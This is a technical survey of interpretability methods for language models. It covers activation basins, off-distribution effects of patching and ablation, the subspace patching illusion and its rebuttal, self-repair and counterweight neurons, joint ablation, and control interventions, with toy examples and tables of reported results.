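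Another explanation is that activations lie in separate basins and later layers pull a disturbed activation back towards the nearest basin. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) rotated activations along circles through pairs of real activations in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They measured how fast the state a few layers later moved as the angle changed. Between two real activations, the speed rose to a peak, which marks a barrier between basins. Pairs of synthetic activations with similar statistics generally had no such barrier. The barrier's height separated real from synthetic pairs with an AUROC of at least 0.94 in every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

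Finlayson and colleagues also tested whether the basins affect the output. They steered a Llama model from English to Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each token so that the activation landed at the bottom of the next basin. On web text, 6.6 percent of the predicted tokens were not Chinese, compared with 8.2 percent for the best fixed strength, tuned on Wikipedia. The gain is small but supports the idea that steering works by moving activations between basins.

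Basins could also produce an exponent above 2. Suppose an activation has two flat walls, each one unit away, in directions at right angles. A push straight at either wall reaches it after one unit, but a push halfway between the two directions has to travel 1.41 units, as in the last row of the table of exponents. If contrastive directions point at neighbouring basins and random ones do not, the two groups would differ much as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found. They mention broad basins as a possible source of plateaus, along with a mechanism that returns activations to a lower-dimensional surface on which real activations lie.

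Heimersheim and Mendel reasoned that if a network suppresses small disturbances around any realistic set of features, activations built by combining a few sparse-autoencoder features should also have plateaus. Giglemiani and colleagues built such activations and matched several statistical and geometric properties of real ones, but the plateaus did not appear, which counts against the simplest version of error correction. Either the autoencoder's features are not the ones the network uses, or a plateau depends on which features occur together. Basins around familiar combinations would explain such a dependence more naturally than a separate threshold for each feature.

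The clearest difference between the explanations is that superposition implies more privileged directions than the space has dimensions, while a few thresholds or neighbouring basins do not. The 33 contrastive directions are far fewer than a language model's thousands of dimensions, so they cannot show which explanation is right. A stronger test would check for exponents above 2 among pairs drawn from more candidate features than the space has dimensions.

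## Interventions that create states the network never reaches

The plateau experiments showed that a network responds differently around real activations than around synthetic ones with similar statistics. An intervention can therefore change the output merely because it produces an off-distribution activation, an internal state unlike any the network reaches on real inputs. Later layers were never trained on such states, so a researcher may attribute a change in output to the altered information when the unfamiliar state caused it.

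Removal, noise and patching can each create states the network never reaches, but in different ways. Removal breaks the link between a subspace and the rest of the activation. If two units always have the same value, overwriting one can make their values differ, even if the new value is common by itself. With zero ablation, the new value may be one that never occurs. Isotropic noise moves the activation in every direction, including the many in which real activations hardly vary. Where the natural standard deviation is 0.1, noise with s = 1 typically moves the activation ten standard deviations. Patching combines two real activations, but the combination may be one that no input produces.

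A state the network never reaches can mislead researchers in two ways. It can break a behaviour that never depended on the removed information, or it can produce the behaviour they predicted by a route that the intact network does not use. The second error is harder to notice because the result seems to confirm the prediction.

### Swapping coordinates

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues prove that patching sometimes has to leave the region of real activations. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. A patch keeps the first coordinate of one activation, c + (a₁, a₂), and takes the second from another, c + (b₁, b₂). The result is c + (a₁, b₂), which lies outside the disc whenever

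a₁² + b₂² > r²

In the worst case, the two activations are c + (r, 0) and c + (0, r). The patched activation is then c + (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre c.

The proof shows only that some swaps leave the disc. If activations filled the disc evenly, about 9 percent of random swaps would leave it. If they lay on a thin ring, nearly all swaps would leave the ring. A box with sides parallel to the axes is the only convex region that no swap can leave, because each coordinate of a box can take any value in its range regardless of the others.

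Grant and colleagues also measured how far altered activations depart from real ones for three methods in language models: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and patching with a version of distributed alignment search. They used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the altered activations were further from the real ones than two sets of real activations were from each other. They stress that this does not make the methods' conclusions wrong, since a departure may have no consequences.

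### Harmless and harmful departures

Adding a departure v to an activation h is harmless to the next layer's computation if the layer's weights W map v to zero, so that W(h + v) = Wh. More generally, v is harmless if adding it to real activations never changes the network's output. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a component, replacing a large positive value with a small positive one may create a combination of values that never otherwise occurs, but the output stays the same.

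The harm from putting a network in a state it never normally reaches also depends on what the researcher is claiming. Such a state can leave the final output unchanged but still alter the layers in between, which matters if the claim is about those layers.

Harmful departures from the network's normal states activate pathways that real inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues give an example with four input units, h1 to h4, and three ReLU units, whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A. The third ReLU unit computes max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), which is zero for every real input. Each class has two kinds of input, and the difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

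| Input | ReLU unit 1 | ReLU unit 2 | ReLU unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the difference turns both kinds of B into A, but the first kind changes class only through the third unit, which the network does not use to recognise A. The class changes alone would make the steering experiment look like a complete success.

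The new activity can also have effects that the test does not reveal. In an extended version of the example, the same third unit and a signal from the context both feed a class C. The steered network still answers A when that signal is below 0.75, but answers C when it is above 0.75. The intact network answers C only above 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts with weak signals would miss this side effect.

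### Keeping edits close to real activations

Grant and colleagues' remedy applies to patches with a learned rotation. While learning the rotation, they add a penalty that pulls each patched activation towards the average of real activations in which the variables have the values the patch is supposed to produce. If the patch should set the first variable to 3 and the second to 1, they average activations from inputs where both of these hold.

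In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty kept patched activations closer to those the network normally produces, without lowering the patch's accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone instead of on behaviour reduced the earth mover's distance along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99 percent.

Across 30 training runs, the learned rotations were less accurate on classes outside the training set when the departures were larger, and the size of the departure accounted for 73 percent of the variance in accuracy. However, the runs used three kinds of training, so the training method may explain some of this correlation.

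The remedy needs real activations with the right combination of values. The language model's dataset contained few, so the researchers had to generate a suitable input for each patch. No such input exists for many removals, because every real sentence has some value of the property removed. The average may also be a poor target. In the ReLU example, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0, so the network would not classify it as A. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty shrinks both harmless and harmful departures, and that a small departure can still activate an unused pathway.

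Another approach is to steer along the curve on which real activations lie. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares this with steering in a straight line, using activations that represent the mean of a distribution, with means between 300 and 700. Moving in a straight line between two average activations gave predictions unlike those for any distribution of the intended width, while following a curve fitted to the averages kept the predictions much closer to the target. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also steers this way, choosing a point in the coordinates of the curve or surface and mapping it back to an activation. Both methods require a good estimate of the curve or surface, and any error in the estimate moves the edited activation off the real one.

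### The subspace patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a patch can seem to locate a feature in a direction that the network does not use. In its smallest example, a network takes a number x, computes three hidden units h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h2 + h3, which equals x. h1 varies with the input but does not affect the output. The output depends on h2, but h2 is always 0, so only h3 carries x to the output.

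The direction v = (0.71, 0.71, 0) combines h1 and h2. The table shows what happens when we run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = 5.

| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The projections onto v are 0.71 and 3.54, so the patch adds 2.83v, or (2, 2, 0). This raises h2 by half of the difference in h1, and the output multiplies h2 by 2. Patching v therefore works as well as patching h3, although v has no h3 component. It does so by giving h2 a value that no input produces.

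Removal has the same problem. Zeroing the projection onto v turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes 0 for every x, just as it does when we zero h3. Mean ablation also makes the output look equally dependent on v and h3. Noise along v causes twice the average squared change in the output that equal noise along h3 does. Neither removal nor noise would show that v is the wrong direction.

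Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on a name-completion task. To pick the name that appears only once in the prompt, the model uses a signal about which of the two names came first. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this. Distributed alignment search still found a direction among the MLP's hidden units that seemed to carry the signal.

Their test splits such a direction into the part that the MLP's output weights use and the part they cancel. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so its output weights cancel at least three quarters of the dimensions. If the direction is real, they reasoned, patching only the used part should work nearly as well. They ran a similar test on a direction in the residual stream, where they counted a part as used if the three heads that copy names could read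 it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports these results:

| Patched part | MLP: fall in logit difference | MLP: answers flipped | Stream: fall in logit difference | Stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Used part only | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Unused part only | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

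A fall of more than 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. In the residual stream, the direction and its used part have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the direction's effect disappears when its unused part is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden units pick up traces of the signal, many of them in dimensions that the output weights cancel. A search can combine such a trace with a direction that affects the output. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they found a direction with an even stronger effect.

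### The reply and what remains in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, object to both the word "illusion" and the test. They point out that h3, the direction that really carries x in the toy network, also fails the test. The part of h3 that the network uses is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20 percent of the effect.

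That figure depends on leaving the used part shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues rescaled it to length 1 in their experiments. Rescaling gives h3 an output of 5, the full effect, so h3 passes, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make it look worse. But v passes too, because its used part points in the same direction. In a network with a single output, only one direction affects that output, so the test cannot distinguish v from h3. The MLP in GPT-2 writes 768 numbers, so the used parts of two directions could differ there.

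Wu and colleagues also make a more general objection that does not depend on the scaling. In the toy network, real activations vary only along (0.71, 0, 0.71), and half of this direction's squared length lies in the ignored unit h1. Yet patching along it produces (5, 0, 5), the network's real activation for x = 5. So a direction with a large unused part is not necessarily spurious. They see no reason why the variation in real activations should avoid the dimensions that later weights cancel.

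They also question the evidence from GPT-2, where the MLP direction flipped only 4.2 percent of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. Cutting the logit difference by about half can mean very little. For example, it could lower the probability of the right answer from 0.505 to 0.5025, which changes nothing in practice. But the model is usually much more confident than that on this task. Its average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a fall of 46.7 percent would lower the odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components normally share such a signal, so one that shifts the odds this much matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

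The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they flipped about 70 percent of answers as intended with a direction in the residual stream and 4 percent with one in the MLP. The groups disagree about what the MLP direction is. One can also describe the toy network as computing x − x + x, with two directions, (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, −0.71, 0), that both carry x but cancel each other. On this view, a patch along one of them stops the cancellation and reveals structure that was already there.

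Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent in the toy network but find it implausible for GPT-2, because exact cancellation would have to occur in nearly every MLP along the signal's path. The experiment with random weights is their best evidence, because if a search can find a direction without any training, finding it doesn't show what the model learned. The patch shows that a change along the direction can alter the answer, but not that the intact model uses the direction to choose a name.

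Comparing the effects of patching one direction and patching the whole component is a useful check. If patching the direction works and patching the whole component does not, either the direction is spurious or other parts of the component cancel its effect. The whole-component result alone is not enough to determine which.

### Measuring how far an intervention strays

A common check compares each altered activation h′ with the clean activation h, and uses pairs of real activations as the standard:

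1. Collect clean activations from many inputs at the same layer and token.
2. For random pairs of them, compute the cosine similarity, the ratio of their lengths and the distance between them, and record the range that covers most pairs.
3. Compute the same three numbers for h′ and h.
4. Repeat the intervention at a control token, where it should have no effect on the behaviour.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) used the cosine and the length ratio this way. They asked Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence in its own answers to trivia questions, to find out whether the model works out its confidence only when asked or has already stored it at the line break after the answer. They tested the activation at the line break by steering it, by mean-ablating it (which they call noising), and by corrupting the answer and then restoring the clean activation.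 They used the token after the line break as the control.

The table shows the shifts at the line break in layer 25. The two steering values are for pushes towards high and low confidence.

| Comparison | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of real activations, middle 90 percent | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Steering by 6 percent of the activation's length | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.96, 1.04 |
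| Steering by 15 percent | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.91, 1.10 |
| Corrupted answer, before restoring | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.995 |

Only the shifts from the weaker steering were well within the natural range, although Kumaran and colleagues conclude that all the shifts were. The stronger steering gave a cosine of 0.992, which is an angle of about 7 degrees, while 95 percent of real pairs are within about 4 degrees of each other.

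The comparison with the control token is stronger evidence. Corrupting the answer shifted the activations at both tokens by similar amounts, but restoring the activations at the line break recovered 24.3 percent of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none (−1.4 percent). The effect of a shift therefore depends on where it occurs. This does not completely rule out the possibility that unusual activations contributed to the effect, because later layers may use more of what is stored at the line break and so respond more to any disturbance there.

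### What these checks miss

The cosine is not very informative when all activations point in nearly the same direction. In Gemma, the activations for two unrelated questions have a cosine of at least 0.998 in most cases, probably because the activations share a large constant offset, so swapping in the activation for an unrelated question would pass the check. Subtracting the mean activation before computing the cosine and the length ratio makes both more informative.

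Mean ablation also looks less natural once the mean is subtracted. The averaged activation looks very natural in the table, but its length after subtraction is zero, and real activations in a space with many dimensions rarely lie that close to their mean, so the average is itself unusual. Kumaran and colleagues note that averaging high-confidence and low-confidence activations does not produce one that represents medium confidence.

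A state can also be close to the original overall but far outside the normal range along one direction. Suppose an activation has length 100, and real activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 along some direction at right angles to it. A push of 3 along that direction is a shift of 30 standard deviations, yet the new state has a cosine similarity of 0.9996 with the original and a length ratio of 1.0004, so it would pass almost any check based on cosine or length. If a is the component along this direction and a later unit computes max(0, a − 1), the unit is off for real inputs but outputs 2 after the push.

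Researchers can check whether an intervention has created a state the network never reaches by measuring the shift along each edited direction in standard deviations. They can also count the later units that switch on after the intervention but never do so on real inputs. Neither check detects unnatural combinations of activations across tokens. When Kumaran and colleagues restored the clean line break, its activation was natural, but the corrupted answer before it was not, and no real text produces the two together.

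Grant and colleagues propose a procedure that measures the consequences of a departure as well as its size. It finds the real activations of the intended class that are nearest to h′, fits a flat surface to them by PCA, projects h′ onto that surface, and takes the remainder as the departure. It then adds the departure to many other real activations and counts it as harmless if the output never changes by more than a small tolerance. This would detect the push of 3 in the example above if the later unit affects the output. It can still miss a pathway that matters only in contexts outside the sample, like the switch to class C.

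Another solution is to compare two interventions that are equally strange. Kumaran and colleagues replaced the line break's activation with the one from another question, matched for length. In some swaps the two questions had similar confidence ratings, and in others one rating was high and the other low. Both kinds of swap put a real activation into a text where it does not belong. Swaps between high and low ratings moved the model's stated confidence further towards the other question's than swaps between similar ratings did. Strangeness alone would not explain why the change follows the other question's rating, although the swap may also have carried over something correlated with confidence, such as how familiar the question is.

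## When the rest of the network compensates

Removing an important component can also have little effect, because other parts of the network already supply the same information or make up for the loss.

### Redundancy, self-repair and re-writing

In redundancy, a copy is already active in the intact network, like the duplicate unit in the earlier toy example, and its output stays the same when the original is removed. In self-repair, a later component's output changes and offsets the loss. Re-writing is a special case of self-repair in which later layers restore what was removed, along the same direction of the residual stream, so everything that reads that direction further on works normally again.

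In the table, component A adds 2 to the right answer's logit, and component B comes after it. The total cannot exceed 2, just as accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent.

| What B does | B, intact | Total, intact | B without A | Total without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies A's information | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Acts as a dormant backup | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cancels 70 percent of A | −1.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

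If B is a copy or a backup of A, removing A alone has no effect, even though removing both would lose the answer. If B cancels most of A, removing A lowers the total by only 0.6, though A adds 2. The 0.6 is A's true net effect, because B was already cancelling the other 1.4 before the removal and nothing made up for the loss of A afterward.

Two more measurements can distinguish these cases. Removing A changes B's output if B is a backup but not if it is a copy. Removing B alone raises the total from 0.6 to 2 if B cancels A, and changes nothing in the other cases. To detect re-writing, one can measure the projection onto the removed direction at each later layer.

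### The Hydra effect and later work on ordinary text

McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the answer's logit if everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how far removing the layer lowers the logit when later layers can respond. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, which is surprising because removal can also break later computations and so would be expected to lower the logit further.

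"The Hydra Effect", named after the monster that grew new heads, found that after an attention layer was resample-ablated, a later attention layer often added more to the answer's logit. Late MLPs that normally lowered this logit also lowered it less. For middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, so dropout can't have caused the compensation.

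In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) resample-ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, on up to a million tokens of ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as the change in the answer's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several model families. On average, it made up for only part of the head's direct effect, but the amount varied widely between tokens and on some tokens exceeded that effect.

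The final normalisation restored roughly 30 percent of a removed head's direct effect. Suppose the answer's logit is 15 and the head contributes 0.5 of that. Removing the head shortens the residual stream vector, so normalisation might multiply everything that remains by 1.02. The logit is then 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component's output has changed.

Some of the remaining self-repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP that normally counteract the head and do so less when it is removed. These neurons varied from prompt to prompt. For one head that Rushing and Nanda examined closely, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16 percent of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

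### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested how four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judge whether a statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, account for about half of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with those from the paired statement cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 53 to 57 percent.

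Suppose a core neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and −2 on its false partner. The midpoint, 1, is what the two statements have in common, and the distance of 3 on either side is the signal that separates them. If an ablation replaces the neuron's normal value a with v, and m is the midpoint, the dose is

dose = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes exactly the signal, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value.

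| Replacement | v | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Dataset mean, if it is 2.5 | 2.5 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Value from another true statement | 3.4 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

Zero ablation removes the signal from the true statement and also adds a third of the opposite signal, the one for "false". On the false statement, it leaves a third of the original signal in place. Pairs with less contrast get larger doses. If the value is 1.5 on the true statement and 0.5 on the false one, zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement's value.

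The dose in an ordinary ablation therefore depends on the data and differs for every pair. Ahmad and colleagues calculated these doses from recorded activations. Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the dataset is balanced, but on some pairs its dose was as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resample ablation from a balanced set of statements gives a dose of roughly 1 or −1 with about equal probability, so half the time it changes very little.

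### A line instead of a switch

They then measured how later units respond to the dose. For each unit, they replaced its activation with the one it had on the partner statement, where they had set the core to the mirror-image value. The unit's contribution is how far this lowers the right answer's lead. A negative contribution means that the unit was working against the right answer. They found that

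contribution = own + g × dose

Here "own" is the contribution at dose 0, which comes from information that reaches the unit by other routes. The slope g is the strength of the unit's link to the core. They call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

One counterweight in Mistral has an own part of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. Its contribution is −0.79 in the intact network, −0.39 when the core's signal is absent and about 0 when that signal is reversed. The neuron opposes the right answer from the start, rather than switching on after an ablation. Its opposition weakens in proportion to the loss of the core's signal, so someone who saw only the network before and after an ablation would record the change as repair.

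The apparent repair would also depend on the dose. Removing the signal exactly would raise this neuron's contribution by 0.40. With the core values of 4 and −2 from the example, zero ablation would raise it by 0.53 on the true statement and 0.27 on the false one. Differences in dose could therefore explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text.

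### How good the evidence is

The researchers tested 81 later units in the four models, mostly MLP neurons along with some directions in attention heads. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, with 52 acting as counterweights and 16 as relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the cutoff.

To test the straight line, they fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at 1/2 and −1/2. The typical error was 9 percent of a unit's range. The lines explained 65 percent of the variance at the new doses in Mistral, 80 percent in Gemma and about 90 percent in Llama and Qwen. To reach this accuracy, the lines needed one own part for true statements and another for false ones. With a single own part for both, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each unit's average.

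The new doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would have predicted them fairly well. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error. The response is therefore smooth and only slightly curved, which counts against a sharp switch.

The line also fails beyond a dose of −1, where the core's value is more extreme than its partner's. The response levels off there, and only 10 of the 68 units stayed on their lines. This affects how to read the study's most striking result, that counterweights end up supporting the original answer. Of the 53 units for which the study located a change of sign, 32 changed only beyond −1. At any dose that real inputs produce, most of those that were counterweights would still oppose the right answer, though less strongly.

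The slopes seem to come from the trained network and not just from the method. Within each model, units whose input weights aligned better with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But the alignment doesn't predict whether a slope is positive or negative, and it correlates just as strongly with the unit's contribution in the intact network.

A second test used the name-completion circuit that earlier researchers had mapped in GPT-2 small, so the components were not chosen for this study. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit responded linearly, and all seven acted as counterweights. The head with the steepest slope, −0.89, was already known to suppress whatever token the model is about to predict. Five of the seven were backup heads, with slopes of only −0.02 to −0.13. At least for this intervention, most of the apparent repair came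 from weaker suppression and little from the backup heads.

### One explanation or several

The evidence for a single explanation comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer. The researchers also chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "wrong", and they note that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays reflects this choice. The sample may have missed units that compensate in other ways, such as by changing which positions an attention head attends to.

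The size of the effect also varies greatly between models, with counterweights offsetting a good deal of the damage in Qwen and very little in Llama. When the core in Qwen went from its own value to its partner's, the strongest counterweight's opposition fell by 2.4 logits per statement, while the right answer's lead fell by 5.2. In Llama, the slopes of all 18 counterweights add up to only 0.10, so their combined contribution would rise by about 0.2 logits over the same range, against a fall of 2.1 in the lead. Neither figure measures what share of all compensation comes from counterweights.

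Normalisation remains a separate cause. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that it explains at most 4.5 percent of the change in the units they checked. But they replaced one value with another, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream, while deleting a component usually does. They say their check does not carry over to deletion, so it does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of roughly 30 percent. Freezing the normalisation factor at its original value during an ablation removes this cause.

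Dormant backups are harder to rule out. A unit with an own part of 0.1 and a slope of −0.1 contributes nothing in the intact network and 0.1 once the core's signal is gone. A single removal can't distinguish it from a backup that becomes active only when the core fails. Consistent with this, Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small also began to copy names when given the residual stream that the main name-copying heads normally read. The backups may respond to the same cue as the main heads, with something between the two sets of heads normally cancelling it. In that case, "backup" and "standing opposition" would partly describe the same arrangement.

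Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component with no link to the core in the intact network could respond only after an ablation, and that their results do not rule this out elsewhere. There is good evidence that standing opposition is a cause of apparent self-repair in the two tasks they studied, but only weak evidence that it is the only cause.

### What graded changes add

Scaling a component down in steps can show whether another component responds in proportion or switches on at a threshold. A single ablation gives only two points, which fit either pattern. If we halve A in the opening table, the cancelling component's output goes from −1.4 to −0.7, whereas a backup with a threshold might stay at 0 until A is almost gone.

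In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found proportional opposition between consecutive layers without selecting units for a task. In five of seven model families, each layer's output tended to oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When the researchers multiplied one layer's output by factors from 0 to 2, the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the factor.

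The next layer's opposition was also selective. For the strongest parts of a layer's output, it cancelled some directions almost completely and reinforced others by about half. A perturbation's effect can therefore depend on whether the next layer cancels its direction. This may be one reason the models in Guda's study largely recovered from a single rotation.

At a factor of 0, which removes the layer's output, the similarity became positive. This is direct evidence that the next layer was writing some of the missing content back. The effect was strongest in the early layers and seems to be the end of the same gradual trend. Patrawala and colleagues caution that such extreme settings create states the model never normally reaches, and that a separate repair mechanism may be responsible. They found no opposition between adjacent layers in GPT-2, so it is unlikely to explain the backup behaviour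 there. This is another sign that compensation has several causes.

Amplifying a component above its normal value also helps distinguish a counterweight from a dormant backup. A counterweight should oppose the amplified component more strongly, while a dormant backup should do nothing. Ahmad and colleagues stopped at a dose of 1, so their data do not include this comparison.

### What joint removal adds

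Graded changes to A cannot reveal a redundant copy, because its output never changes. One has to remove both.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small's name-completion task. The correct name leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and removing the three heads that copy the correct name to the output reduces that lead by only 0.28. Removing those three along with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

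Their method finds such backups by measuring each candidate twice:

1. Remove the candidate from the intact network and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the main components, then remove the candidate as well, and measure the further change.
3. Subtract the first result from the second.

In the opening table, the effect of removing B grows from 0 to 2 if B is a copy or a backup, and stays at 0 if B does nothing. If B cancels A, the effect falls from 1.4 to 0. Gong and colleagues prove that tests on single components of the intact network can give identical results for a dormant backup and an irrelevant component, so the second measurement is sometimes the only way to tell them apart.

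On the name-completion task, this score separated the eight known backup heads from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for removing heads one at a time. When different heads were removed first, matched to the correct ones for depth and damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, which is worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. But only 8 of the 141 candidates were backups, so even a high AUROC leaves many false positives near the top of the ranking.

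Freezing a component at its original output while A is removed shows whether it is a copy or a backup, which the growth in its effect does not. In the table, the total stays at 2 with a frozen copy but falls to 0 with a frozen backup. When Gong and colleagues froze the heads they had found, the right name's lead dropped sharply, so the outputs of at least some of those heads must change after the removal. But freezing does not distinguish a backup from a counterweight, because it also prevents a counterweight's opposition from weakening.

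Joint interventions matter for graded tests too, because in models with a two-neuron core, changing one neuron leaves the other sending its signal to the counterweights. In Mistral, changing both neurons at low doses moved the counterweights more than the combined effect of changing each one separately. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, but in Gemma the joint effect at a dose of −1 was 0.43, slightly less than the sum of the separate effects, 0.34 and 0.13.

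The main obstacle to joint removal is the number of combinations. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form more than 10,000 pairs, and a backup may appear only when three heads are removed at once. Starting from a known set of main components reduces the work to two measurements per candidate, but the researcher has to identify that set first, and removing components one at a time may miss some of its members.

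## Controls, reporting and reading the two tests together

Removing a component along with its suspected backups might damage a network because so much is removed, whatever those components were for. Every intervention carries some of this risk, so researchers also run control interventions that have the same side effects but do not target the property being studied, and compare the results.

### What each control rules out

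No single control shares all the side effects, so a good experiment combines several.

| Control | What to do | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rank | Remove a random subspace of the same rank | Losing any few dimensions causes the effect |
| Equal length | On each input, add a random vector as long as the one the removal subtracts | Moving the activation that far causes the effect |
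| Equal share | Remove a random subspace that holds as much of the activation's variance | Losing any heavily used part causes the effect |
| Same layers | Remove as many other heads or units from the same layers | These layers are fragile in general |
| Unrelated task | Measure performance on something that should not need the property | The intervention damages everything |
| Positive control | Intervene on something known to matter | The test cannot detect an effect |

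A random subspace of the same rank is a common but weak control. It usually holds a far smaller share of the activation than the chosen subspace, as in Guda's rotation experiment, so the comparison may show only that a large change has more effect than a tiny one.

To match the share, one can build random directions from principal components, along which activations are uncorrelated. If the target variance is v, choose a component a with a higher variance v_a and a component b with a lower variance v_b, then combine them:

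r = cos(t) a + sin(t) b, where cos²(t) = (v − v_b)/(v_a − v_b)

To build a control direction r with a target variance v, one can combine two principal components, p₁ with variance above v and p₂ with variance below it. Set as r = cos(t)p₁ + sin(t)p₂, the direction has variance exactly v for the right angle t. For example, if the target is 4 and the components have variances of 10 and 1, cos²(t) is 1/3. Different pairs of components give different controls, and a subspace of higher rank needs a separate pair for each direction. Zero ablation also removes the mean activation, so its controls should come from PCA run without subtracting the mean.

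*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) combined several controls in a small language model that had learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text. Four attention heads in the first layer seemed to retrieve the word. The table shows the effect of removing these heads from the fully trained model.

| Heads removed | Retrieval accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.71 |
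| The four chosen heads | 15.1% | 1.82 |
| Four others in the same layer | 84.7% | 1.80 |
| All 16 in the layer | 12.9% | 3.96 |

Removing the four control heads raised the loss on ordinary text almost as much as removing the chosen heads did, but it did not impair retrieval. This makes them a better control than idle heads, whose removal would have had no effect. Removing the whole layer gives an upper bound on the damage, and removing the chosen four heads impairs retrieval almost as much.

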